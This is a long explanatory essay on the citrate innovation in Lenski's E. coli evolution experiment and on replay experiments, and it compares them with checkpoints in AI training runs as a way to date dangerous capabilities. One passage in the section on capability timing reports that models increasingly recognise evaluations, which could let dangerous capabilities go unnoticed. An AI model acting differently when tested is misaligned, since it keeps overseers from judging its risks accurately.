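# What laboratory evolution can teach about the sudden appearance of new capabilities in AI training

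## Evolution experiments and training runs

In experimental evolution, biologists grow organisms, usually microbes, for many generations under controlled conditions and record how they change. AI training is broadly similar in that a computer program adjusts a neural network in many small steps until the network does well on some numerical measure. Biologists have seen a bacterial population gain a new ability after years without any sign of it, while populations that began identical to it never did. If something similar can happen during AI training, a dangerous ability could appear without warning. Biologists can investigate such events because they keep frozen samples of the ancestors and can restart evolution from any of them, and AI developers also keep saved copies of their models.

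### The long-term evolution experiment

Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He wanted to find out how far evolution repeats itself when everything except chance is the same. He planned to run the experiment for 2,000 generations, or about ten months. By November 2025 the populations had reached 82,500 generations (Barrick, 2025, *Return of the coli*). Jeffrey Barrick, a former postdoctoral researcher with Lenski, has run the experiment since 2022.

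Lenski's *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* describes a deliberately simple daily routine. Someone in the laboratory moves 0.1 mL of each culture into 9.9 mL of fresh liquid medium. The cells multiply until they run out of glucose, when each flask holds about 500 million of them, and then sit until the next day's transfer. The population grows a hundredfold each day, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on it in the presence of oxygen. One of the twelve populations began to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations, and none of the others had by generation 75,000.

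Each population descends from a single cell of one strain. Earlier selection experiments, mostly on fruit flies, had started from mixed stock, so when two populations changed in the same way, the cause could be a variant that both had inherited. In the LTEE, a helpful mutation has to arise separately in each flask, and the bacteria have no known means of swapping genes. Half the populations carry a marker that doesn't affect growth but turns their colonies white instead of red on a test plate, which helps researchers notice when one flask has contaminated another. There are twelve populations because the incubators hold flasks in multiples of twelve, but twelve is not many for estimating the chance of a rare event. If a trait appears in one of the twelve, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying chance runs from about 0.2% to 38%.

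A mutation is a change in a cell's DNA that is random in the sense that it does not arise because the cell needs it. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski (2017) recounts how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that bacteria could be resistant to a virus before encountering it. Natural selection acts on the variation that mutation supplies. Variants better suited to the conditions leave more descendants and so become common. Genetic drift is the part of reproductive success that is due to luck. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos classify selection as the deterministic process that makes outcomes repeat, and mutation and drift as chance processes.

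Most of the randomness in the LTEE comes from the transfers, when a pipette leaves behind 99 of every 100 cells however well they grow. Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) measured the effect in *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*. The standard approximation for the chance that a new beneficial mutation gets established is 2*s*/σ², where *s* is its advantage and σ² is the variance in the number of descendants a cell leaves from one transfer to the next. For the ancestor, σ² was about 1.3. A mutation with a 5% advantage per transfer then has a chance of 0.10/1.3, or roughly 8%, and on average has to arise about thirteen times before it gets established. Ascensao and colleagues also found that σ² had diverged between the two populations they studied, enough that the same mutation is generally about twice as likely to get established in one as in the other.

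Fitness here means growth rate relative to the ancestor. To measure it, the laboratory mixes evolved bacteria with ancestors of the other colour, grows them together under the usual conditions, and counts colonies before and after. If the evolved bacteria double seven times while the ancestors double five times, their relative fitness is 7/5, or 1.4. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population gained about 70%, and a typical pair of populations differed by only a few percent. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested nine populations and found that fitness rose by about another 5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. By this overall measure, evolution in the flasks has been fairly repeatable, so it is odd that only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

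### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers in those operations that training can adjust. A large language model has billions of weights. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth.

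In a gradient step, the training program computes the average loss on a batch of text. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, the simplest version is *w* ← *w* − η*g*, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Many large runs use AdamW, a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. These averages make up the optimizer state. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small language model for Tamil, plots the loss over 95,368 steps and 50 billion tokens, or about half a million tokens a step. Larger runs use trillions of tokens.

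Chance enters a training run mainly through the random starting weights and the shuffled order of the training text. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so a developer who records the seed can recreate the same weights and order. Two runs that differ only in seed are the nearest thing in machine learning to two of Lenski's flasks. A training step is less like a mutation, which may help or harm, because the training program calculates each gradient step to reduce the loss on the current batch.

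Training also comes in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sets out a typical order. Pretraining first trains the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Midtraining continues this on selected text, and long-context extension continues it on longer documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example conversations, computing the loss only on the assistant's replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

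So the conditions change several times during a training run, while the flasks have had the same medium since 1988. A new ability could appear at any stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. A change of stage can also make a loss curve misleading. The Agaram loss curve has a step where the developers switched to a new data mix and longer passages of text, but the losses on either side were measured on different data, so the step is not evidence that the model itself changed suddenly.

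### Frozen samples and checkpoints

Every 500 generations, or 75 days, Lenski's laboratory mixes part of each culture with glycerol, which protects the cells, and freezes it at −80°C. In the early years it did so every 100 generations. The cells survive, so researchers can thaw bacteria from generation 10,000 and generation 40,000 and compare them side by side. They can also run a replay experiment, in which they let bacteria from several points in a population's history evolve again and compare how often an outcome recurs. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) applies this method from laboratory evolution to evolving computer programs.

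The counterpart in AI is the checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The weights alone are enough to test what the model could do at that moment, but resuming the run faithfully also requires the optimizer state and the position in the data. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026), in *SwaFlow*, released something close to Lenski's freezer, with 386 full training states that include both, saved at intervals of 40 billion tokens or less. The published code can rebuild the data order from a seed, so anyone can find out which documents a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint. The learning rate stays constant after a warm-up, so later checkpoints from one run differ only in the data they were trained on. In one test, Oba and colleagues branched off from the states at 1.9 trillion tokens, changed a single feature of the training, and used the continuing run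 as the control. Most of these models are of an unusual type that recovers text from noise, but three of the four sizes also have an ordinary next-token model trained on the same data in the same order.

The suite lacks replication. Its main runs differ in size and type and all share one data order, so anyone who wanted the equivalent of twelve flasks would have to start new branches with new seeds.

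Researchers also need to track what a restart restores and what it changes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed an OLMo 2 model from its public checkpoint at step 1,907,359. The study loaded the weights and optimizer state, started a new stage of training from the beginning of that stage's data, and reused the original developers' seed for the data order, with substitutes for some of the text. The software did not restore the state of the random-number generator, which matters less when, as in that study, the network uses no dropout (random silencing of units during training). Thawing similarly disturbs bacteria, and some glycerol from the frozen sample goes into the flask and feeds them for a day or two. So when someone knocks over a flask, Lenski's laboratory restarts from the previous day's refrigerated cultures, and it uses frozen samples only when it must.

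A frozen population sample can contain several lineages, any of which may later take over, whereas a checkpoint contains one model. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Lenski's group expected each helpful mutation to drive out its competitors, but instead found branches with different mutations living side by side for long periods. Restarting from a sample also introduces chance in a way that restarting from a checkpoint may not. Thawed bacteria acquire new mutations every time, but a training run restarted with the same seed and data will follow much the same course, apart from small hardware rounding differences that can grow over time. A developer who wants to sample what else might have happened therefore has to change the seed deliberately.

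Neither method can date a new ability more closely than the gap between the saved points on either side of it. A population sampled every 500 generations has about 165 samples by generation 82,500, and a SwaFlow run of two trillion tokens has about 50 public checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which nine open models acquire skills, used about twenty checkpoints per model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would let an outsider tell which stage an ability appeared in, but perhaps not much more.

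### Why the timing of a capability matters

A capability is something a model can do at or above a stated level on a stated test. Dangerous capabilities include finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software and helping a novice make a biological weapon. According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice make such a weapon.

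A model can do harm before its release, so testing only the finished version is not enough. A thief can copy an intermediate checkpoint, the developer's staff may be using one, and in some forms of reinforcement learning the model takes actions on live software. If a capability appears 60% of the way through a run, every later checkpoint has it, but those checkpoints are protected by the security the developer thought the earlier ones needed.

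Knowing when a capability appeared also narrows down the cause. If the capability is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, the developer knows which stage and which data to examine, and could go back to the earlier checkpoint and try something different. That would usually be much cheaper than starting over, since a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Testing earlier checkpoints might also give more accurate results, though this is more speculative. The Safety Report notes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. A checkpoint that already has the capability but cannot yet recognise a test might avoid this problem, but developers cannot count on the capability appearing first.

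All of this takes effort, and how much is worthwhile depends on how capabilities arrive. If they grew smoothly, a developer could test occasionally and extrapolate. The Safety Report says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. If so, a clean result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next.

The comparison with the LTEE raises two questions. The first is whether dangerous capabilities arise in training as growth on citrate did in the experiment, late and quickly, in one run but not in others that began the same, and after earlier changes that nobody noticed. The second is whether developers can learn how likely a capability was to arise from different points in training by restarting many times from saved checkpoints, as biologists restart evolution from frozen samples. The answers could differ, since training might turn out to be far more predictable than evolution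 and replays would still be a good way to find that out.

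## The citrate trait: a late innovation in one population of twelve

### A food supply nobody intended

The flasks of the LTEE have always held much more food than the bacteria could use. The medium contains 139 µM (micromoles per litre) of glucose and about 1,700 µM of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. Lenski kept the glucose low to limit the number of cells, but the high citrate level is a historical accident. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment...*, trace it to a 1950 recipe for isolating mutants with penicillin, which kills more reliably when citrate is present. About 10 µM is enough to help *E. coli* take up iron, but later laboratories kept using the recipe without reducing the citrate.

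*E. coli* cannot normally get this citrate into its cells. It has a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, but switches the gene on only when there is no oxygen, and the laboratory shakes the flasks to keep them aerated. The inability to grow on citrate in oxygen is so reliable that microbiologists use it to tell *E. coli* from other bacteria. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, more than a century of laboratory work on *E. coli* had produced only one report of an exception, in 1982. Any population that evolved the ability to switch on *citT* in oxygen would have a large food supply to itself, but none did for over 30,000 generations.

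### The cloudy flask of 2003

In 2003 the flask holding Ara−3, one of the twelve populations, turned much cloudier than the others because it contained far more cells. Contamination was the obvious explanation, since many other bacteria can grow on citrate in oxygen and a single stray cell could have multiplied to fill the flask. Lenski's group ended the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. They recognised only after the restart that the *E. coli* itself had begun to grow on citrate.

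Genome sequences later confirmed this. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) built a family tree of Ara−3 from the mutations its members shared. The Cit+ cells all sat on one branch, next to relatives that could not use citrate, whereas a contaminant would not have fit on the tree.

The frozen samples also showed that the trait appeared before the flask turned cloudy. A very weak Cit+ variant was already present in the sample from generation 31,500, but the population did not expand until about generation 33,000, more than seven months later at 6.6 generations a day. Someone handled the flask every day during those months without noticing the variant, because the only routine sign of growth on citrate was cloudiness, and a few cells that grow poorly on citrate do not make a flask cloudy.

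### How a silent gene came on

Blount and colleagues sequenced 29 clones (each the descendants of one cell) from different points in the population's history. Nine were Cit+, meaning they could grow on citrate in oxygen, and all nine had at least one extra copy of a 2,933-base stretch of DNA directly next to the original. The ancestor and the Cit− clones, which could not grow this way, had only the original.

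An extra copy of a silent gene would normally be silent too, but this copy of *citT* became active because of where it landed. A cell starts reading a gene at its promoter, a short sequence in front of the gene that also helps determine when the cell reads it. The duplicated stretch starts in the tail of the gene *citG*, runs through *citT* and another gene, *rna*, and stops just inside a fourth gene, *rnk*. The promoter of *rnk* works in oxygen, but in the ancestor it lies behind *citT* and has no effect on it. With two copies end to end, the order becomes *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, start of *rnk*, *citT*, *rna*, *rnk*. The *rnk* promoter at the end of the first copy now lies in front of the second *citT*, so the cell reads from that promoter into *citT* and makes the transporter in oxygen.

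To test this explanation, Blount and colleagues inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a Cit− clone from generation 32,000, which became weakly Cit+. They also isolated 13 Cit− descendants of a Cit+ clone, and all 13 had lost the extra DNA. In a separate test, they replaced *citT* with genes that make cells glow. The normal control region of *citT* produced no light above background in oxygen, while the new arrangement produced small bursts of light in evolved cells at the time of day when the *rnk* promoter was most active.

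The bacteria already had a working transporter, and a copying error changed the conditions under which they made it, so they did not need a new protein.

### Actualization and refinement

Blount and colleagues divide the history of the trait into three phases. Potentiation covers the changes that made the trait more likely to appear later. Actualization is the step that first produced the trait, in this case the duplication. Refinement covers the changes that then made it effective. Actualization is the easiest to study because a cell either has the duplication or does not.

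The first version of the trait was very weak. After the rebuilt clone ran out of glucose, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, and then grew briefly and inconsistently. Transfers in the LTEE happen every 24 hours, but the clone still had a 1.0% fitness advantage over its parent under the usual conditions. Leon and colleagues later competed the earliest known Cit+ strain against a descendant that had lost the original duplication, and found that the duplication gave a 2.2% advantage.

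A lineage with an advantage of that size spreads slowly. With a 2.2% advantage, it gains about a seventh of a doubling on its rivals each day. Roughly five million cells pass through each transfer, so a lineage that starts as one of those cells would need about three and a half months to reach 1% of the population, even if none of its rivals improved. With a 1.0% advantage, it would need nearly eight months.

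The Cit+ cells then improved in at least two ways, one of which was gaining more copies of the new arrangement. The earliest Cit+ genome had one extra copy, and genomes from the next 1,500 generations had more, including one with nine in a row. To test whether extra copies alone could produce the improvement, Blount and colleagues put the arrangement on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell keeps in many copies, and moved it into a Cit− clone. The modified clone switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a Cit+ clone from generation 33,000.

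The other improvement recovers carbon that the cell loses through the CitT transporter. For each citrate CitT brings in, which has six carbon atoms, it pushes out a smaller molecule such as succinate, which has four. The gene *dctA* encodes a transporter that brings succinate back in, and the cell can then use it or exchange it for more citrate. Quandt and colleagues identified a mutation that switched on *dctA* in 2014, and *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux...* (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, 2015) describes that mutation as the chief refinement. A strain with just the *citT* duplication and this mutation can use all the citrate in the flask within a day.

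It is less clear which improvement made the flask cloudy. Leon and colleagues credit the *dctA* mutation, but in 2012 Blount and colleagues had found it in only one of two Cit+ clones from generation 33,000. The clone without it grew better on citrate, so they doubted that the mutation was responsible. Either change can produce strong growth in a suitable strain, so different Cit+ lineages may have improved in different ways at about the same time.

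Once the trait was strong, the population grew several-fold. Cit− cells survived alongside the Cit+ majority for about another 10,000 generations before dying out, according to Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*. They also found that the Cit+ bacteria still coped badly with citrate. At the end of a day in the usual medium, about 11% of the ancestor's cells were dead, compared with 30% for a Cit+ clone from generation 33,000 and 40% for one from generation 50,000. When they grew twelve new Cit+ populations on citrate alone for 2,500 generations, all twelve evolved to grow faster on it, but more than half the cells of one evolved clone were dead at the end of a day in that medium. Refinement is open-ended, and in this case it increased the number of cells quickly but improved their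 health very slowly.

### What prepared the population

Potentiation has been much harder to explain, and the explanation has changed twice. The evidence for it came from replay experiments, in which Cit+ evolved again more often from later clones than from the ancestor and other early clones. The later genomes must have carried mutations that made the difference, but those mutations had no visible effect of their own to screen for.

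In 2012 Blount and colleagues considered two mechanisms. Earlier mutations might have made the genome more prone to the kind of rearrangement that switches on *citT*, or the rearrangement might have been possible all along but needed other mutations to help the cell much. Geneticists call the second mechanism epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others the cell already has.

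The two mechanisms predict different results when a researcher supplies the rearrangement ready-made. If the only obstacle was getting the rearrangement, it should work equally well in any strain. Blount and colleagues put their plasmid into the ancestor and into one clone from each of the three branches that had coexisted in the population since about generation 20,000. All four could then grow on citrate, but the clone from the branch that had produced Cit+ grew much faster and more consistently than the other three, which is good evidence for epistasis.

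The Cit+ mutants from the replays supported the same conclusion. Blount and colleagues examined 19 of them and found that all had mutations affecting *citT*, but of several kinds. Eight had duplications, no two with the same boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA carrying its own promoter inserted in front of *citT*. If one earlier change had primed the genome for a particular rearrangement, the mutations should have been more alike. Blount and colleagues could not rule out that a general increase in rearrangements also contributed.

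In 2015, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues traced part of the preparation to a mutation in the gene *gltA*. *E. coli* releases acetate when it grows quickly on glucose, and it can feed on the acetate once the glucose is gone. The mutation helped Ara−3 feed on acetate. *gltA* encodes citrate synthase, an enzyme that feeds carbon into the cell's main energy-producing cycle, and the mutation makes the enzyme less sensitive to a molecule that normally inhibits it. When the researchers removed the mutation from the earliest Cit+ strain, the *citT* duplication became very harmful, because cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer. So selection had favoured the *gltA* mutation for its effect on acetate use, and its usefulness for citrate was a side effect. Once the bacteria lived mainly on citrate, further mutations reduced the enzyme's activity again.

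Leon and colleagues tested when in the population's history the duplication would have been beneficial. The first Cit+ cells had only one active copy of the new arrangement, but a plasmid gives a cell many, so the team built a version that inserts a single copy into the chromosome. They added it to the ancestor, to a descendant of the earliest Cit+ strain that had since lost the duplication, and to 23 other clones, and competed each against a control strain that had received only the accompanying antibiotic-resistance gene. The benefit was present at the start and later disappeared, although the team had expected it to appear late.

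| Clones on or near the lineage that led to Cit+ | Effect on fitness of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval | Candidate mutations since the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% | none |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% | *nadR* |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% | *arcB*, *gltA* |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% | a mutation near the *ilv* genes |

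The early benefit is the least certain of these results. For the ancestor alone, it was 1.0%, close to the smallest difference the method can detect. The harm in the middle period is much clearer, and in five of the 23 clones, most of them on side branches, switching on *citT* reduced fitness by more than 20%.

Leon and colleagues suspect that the harm came from adapting to glucose. All twelve populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, which probably speed up the use of glucose by changing the supply of a molecule that regulates many other reactions. In these cells, a transporter that pushes out succinate might upset the balance between burning carbon for energy and using it to build new cells. The *arcB* and *gltA* mutations, which help with acetate, may have restored the balance. Apart from *gltA*, these mutations are only candidates. They occurred on the relevant part of the family tree,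 but so did other mutations.

Leon and colleagues argue that competition kept Cit+ from taking over in the first few years, even if the duplication was slightly useful in the ancestor. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1% or 2%, and some were easy to get because they only required breaking a gene. A weakly Cit+ cell would outgrow its parents but then lose to a neighbour with one of these mutations. Leon and colleagues compared their measurements with two models of how beneficial successful mutations were at different times. At generation 5,000, the benefit of switching on *citT* was average at best among successful mutations. By generation 29,000, the easy gains on glucose were gone, and switching on *citT* was more beneficial than a typical successful mutation. A weakly Cit+ lineage could then last long enough to acquire a second mutation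 that made the trait strong.

They also tested whether the presence of other strains helped. In a mixture with the whole population from generation 31,000, the advantage of switching on *citT* was 0.9%, if anything lower than when the two strains competed alone. This result can be reconciled with a later paper, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation in a long-term evolution experiment*, which links the trait to an interaction in which some cells fed on acetate released by others. Feeding on acetate could have shaped the genome thousands of generations earlier, even if the other strains made no difference by the time Cit+ appeared.

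Blount and colleagues had described potentiation as the phase that makes a trait possible. If the 2018 results from Leon and colleagues are right, a weak version of the trait was possible from the first day, and potentiation was instead a change in its chance of surviving long enough to become strong. The population also did not move steadily towards the trait. Someone who measured its readiness at generations 5,000 and 15,000 would have concluded that it was becoming less ready.

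It also suggests why the other eleven populations have not evolved the trait. Competition from better mutations has faded in all of them, but they all have *nadR* mutations and may be stuck where Ara−3 was at generation 15,000. Among the populations that kept the ancestral mutation rate, only one other has a lasting *gltA* mutation. None of the twelve had lost *citT* or *dctA* by generation 50,000, so the other eleven may still be able to evolve the trait.

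### How fast the trait evolves under direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), at the University of Idaho, argue in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli...* that the trait does not need all this history. They started from the one earlier report of Cit+ *E. coli*, in which Barry Hall obtained the trait in about two weeks, and thought the difference in speed came from the conditions. In the LTEE, cells without the trait still grow every day on glucose, whereas under direct selection only cells with the trait can grow.

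In Van Hofwegen and colleagues' first set of experiments, citrate was the only food. Cell numbers fell for several weeks and then rose again as Cit+ mutants took over, usually within 40 days. In the second set, they added a little glucose or glycerol and transferred the cultures once a week instead of once a day, so the cells had only citrate for most of the week. They obtained 46 independent Cit+ mutants in total, some after as few as 12 generations. Strains without *citT* never produced a Cit+ mutant, and a strain without *dctA* did so once, after 134 days. Like Ara−3, the four mutants they sequenced had extra copies of *citT*, usually with a new promoter in front of it, and changes to *dctA*. They concluded that the rarity of Cit+ in the LTEE was an "artifact of the experimental conditions".

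Counting in generations exaggerates the contrast because starving cells hardly divide. Twelve generations took two weeks in Idaho but take less than two days in the LTEE. The gap is still large in calendar time, since the trait took a few weeks to evolve in Idaho and about 15 years in the LTEE.

The strain matters too. Most of the 46 mutants came from K-12, a different laboratory strain from the one Lenski used. With weekly transfers and the same citrate concentration as in the LTEE, 15 of 16 K-12 cultures became Cit+ within nine weeks, but only 6 of 12 cultures of Lenski's ancestor did. Those six grew only weakly on citrate, and the researchers stopped before a strong version evolved.

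*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016), a commentary published with the paper, proposes an explanation for the delay that does not involve potentiation. Roth and Maisnier-Patin think the trait begins with a large duplication around *citT* that slightly improves growth on citrate. Such duplications are common but unstable, and about 1% of the cells that have one lose it in each generation. They also tend to slow growth on glucose. Cells in the LTEE grow on glucose for part of every day, so most lineages would lose the duplication before it led to anything better. A 1% loss per generation comes to about 6% a day, slightly more than a 1% fitness advantage would offset. Nobody had found these duplications in the sequenced genomes from before Cit+, which weakens the explanation. Roth and Maisnier-Patin suggest that the cells lost them before sequencing,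 which is possible but needs a direct test.

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog. A 2016 Sandwalk post hostile to the Idaho paper, *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization in the LTEE*, quotes much of the reply. They accepted the data and pointed out that their own replays had already produced Cit+ within weeks when they spread the right clones on plates with little food except citrate. They argued that finding conditions that speed up the trait's evolution does not show that it was fast or common in the LTEE. They objected more strongly to the claim that "no new genetic information" had evolved, arguing that a new book also uses old words. Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the dispute over genetic information drew most of the attention. Taylor's news report *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*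 described the debate as "more about semantics than science".

Still, whether earlier mutations affected the chance of Cit+ in the LTEE is a scientific question. Leon and colleagues argue that starving cells on citrate could not reveal such an effect, because when cells without the mutation cannot divide at all, switching on *citT* is an advantage in any strain and a slower start to growth each day does no harm. When they measured the same change under the LTEE's daily transfers, its effect ranged from clearly harmful to helpful, depending on which mutations the cell already had.

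Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, renewed the case against contingency. The paper responds to a computer model of the LTEE by Root-Bernstein and Bernstein, and its main argument concerns a defect in Lenski's strain. K-12 switches on *dctA* when it senses succinate outside the cell. Lenski's ancestor cannot, because its sensor gene *dcuS* is missing five bases, so it needs an extra mutation that K-12 does not. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of switching on *citT* at about 1 in 10⁵ and the chance of the *dctA* mutation at 1 in 10⁹ or 10¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴ for both. They estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had grown in the LTEE by generation 33,000, so they think the trait appeared when it would be expected by chance. If Lenski had used K-12, they say, all twelve flasks would probably have become Cit+ quickly.

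The defect in *dcuS* probably explains much of the difference between the strains. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues report that one of the Cit+ clones from generation 33,000 had a repaired copy of the gene. But the ancestor and its early descendants all had the defect, so it cannot explain why switching on *citT* helped at generation 29,000 and did harm at generation 15,000. The prediction about K-12 also rests on cultures that starved for days at a time, and the Idaho group did not test K-12 with daily transfers.

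A bigger problem with the probability calculation is that multiplying the two chances makes sense only if cells with the first mutation never reproduce before the second one arrives. At a rate of 1 in 10⁵, every flask would produce about 5,000 cells with an active *citT* each day. If those cells had a lasting advantage, they would spread, and the second mutation would soon occur in one of their millions of descendants. So the waiting time depends mostly on what happens to weakly Cit+ cells, which is what Leon and colleagues measured.

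The Idaho results rule out the strongest reading of the original story, that the ancestor needed tens of thousands of generations of preparation before it could use citrate. It could do so within nine weeks when no other food was available. The results fit well with the finding that the first step was already slightly useful in 1988. They also give reason for caution about any trait that seems out of reach, because a population can go for years without showing an ability that a few weeks of direct selection would bring out. Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggested thawing samples from all twelve populations and giving them longer periods without glucose, to see which ones can still evolve the trait.

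## Replay experiments with bacteria and digital organisms

### Gould's thought experiment

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it play again. He thought each replay would produce a very different living world, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied that separate lineages have often evolved the same adaptations, which suggests that natural selection leaves few good options. Gould regretted that "we can't possibly perform the experiment". That is true for the whole planet, but researchers can replay the evolution of bacteria in a flask by starting again from frozen ancestors.

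In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues distinguish three experimental designs. In parallel replays, identical populations evolve side by side, as the twelve LTEE populations do. In historical difference experiments, populations that have already diverged move to a shared new environment. For example, Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each LTEE population after 2,000 generations and let three copies of each evolve for another 1,000 on maltose, a different sugar. The clones initially differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants soon grew about equally well. In analytic replays, which most researchers call replay experiments, one population restarts from several points in its history. Only this last design can show when an outcome became more likely, and only 5 of the 51 studies in the review used it.

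### Two explanations for a trait that evolved once

Blount, Borland and Lenski devised the analytic replay in 2008 to find out why growth on citrate had evolved so late and in only one population. A common mutation could not be the whole explanation. Each population had already experienced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, so every typical single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each population. Either the trait needed one extremely rare mutation, such as the reversal of a particular stretch of DNA, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or it needed a mutation that could occur, or have an effect, only after certain earlier changes.

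If only the rare mutation mattered, bacteria from every point in the history of Ara−3 should be equally unlikely to become Cit+. If earlier changes also mattered, bacteria from later points should do so more often.

Blount, Borland and Lenski ran three experiments with clones that could not yet grow on citrate. In the first, they started six populations from each of twelve points, from the ancestor to generation 32,500, and kept them under the usual LTEE conditions for about 3,700 generations, or a year and a half. They looked for cloudy flasks every day and tested for weaker growth on citrate every 250 generations. Four populations became Cit+, the earliest after 750 generations.

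The other two experiments were faster and tested many more cells. The researchers spread bacteria on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for colonies to appear. The smaller experiment used 340 plates, with about 390 million cells on each, and lasted 59 days. The larger one used 2,800 plates with 10 to 20 billion cells on each, about 40 trillion in all, and lasted 45 days.

| Starting point | Flasks that produced Cit+ | Plates that produced Cit+ (smaller experiment) | Plates that produced Cit+ (larger experiment) |
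|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Generations 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |

Seventeen Cit+ mutants arose from 13 of the 270 clones, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers shuffled the results among the clones a million times and counted how often the average generation of the successful clones was at least as late as in the real data. This happened in 0.85% of shuffles for the flasks, 0.07% for the smaller plate experiment and 8.2% for the larger one. The larger plate experiment gave the weakest evidence mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight mutants. The combined p-value for the three experiments is below 0.0001.

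There is strong evidence that the chance of evolving Cit+ rose, but much weaker evidence about when. In the larger plate experiment, clones from generations 20,000 to 29,000 produced Cit+ mutants as often as later clones did, while in the other two experiments no clone from before generation 30,500 produced any. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, identifies the largest rise between neighbouring starting points, from 0 of 30 plates at generation 31,500 to 4 of 30 at generation 32,000. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.11 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

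Leon and colleagues later found that switching on *citT* became less useful early on. The replays also could not have detected this drop, because the ancestor's success rate was already zero.

### How unlikely the trait was in the ancestor

To estimate how often the ancestor mutates to Cit+, Blount, Borland and Lenski grew another 280 ancestral cultures and added them to those from the larger plate experiment. None of the 8.4 trillion ancestral cells became Cit+. If the expected number of mutants had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The ancestral mutation rate to Cit+ is therefore probably below 3/(8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation.

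They ran the same test on seven clones that had already produced a Cit+ mutant, and two of 280 cultures produced mutants. For a rare mutation, the rate is −ln(*P*₀)/*N*, where *P*₀ is the share of cultures with no mutant and *N* is the number of cells in each. This gives a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, nearly twice the upper limit for the ancestor, though an estimate from two mutants is very uncertain. The rate is still several hundred times lower than the usual rate for a change to one particular DNA letter, so even these clones needed an unusual genetic change. They had a normal rate for an unrelated mutation, so a generally higher mutation rate does not explain their Cit+ mutants.

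The researchers concluded that the unusual event was a pair of mutations, one before they spread the cells on the plates and one after. Seven of the eight successful plates in the larger experiment had several Cit+ colonies, and one had 137. This pattern is typical when a mutation occurs while the culture is still growing and many descendants inherit it. But no colony appeared for at least eight days, whereas established Cit+ cells form visible colonies in about two.

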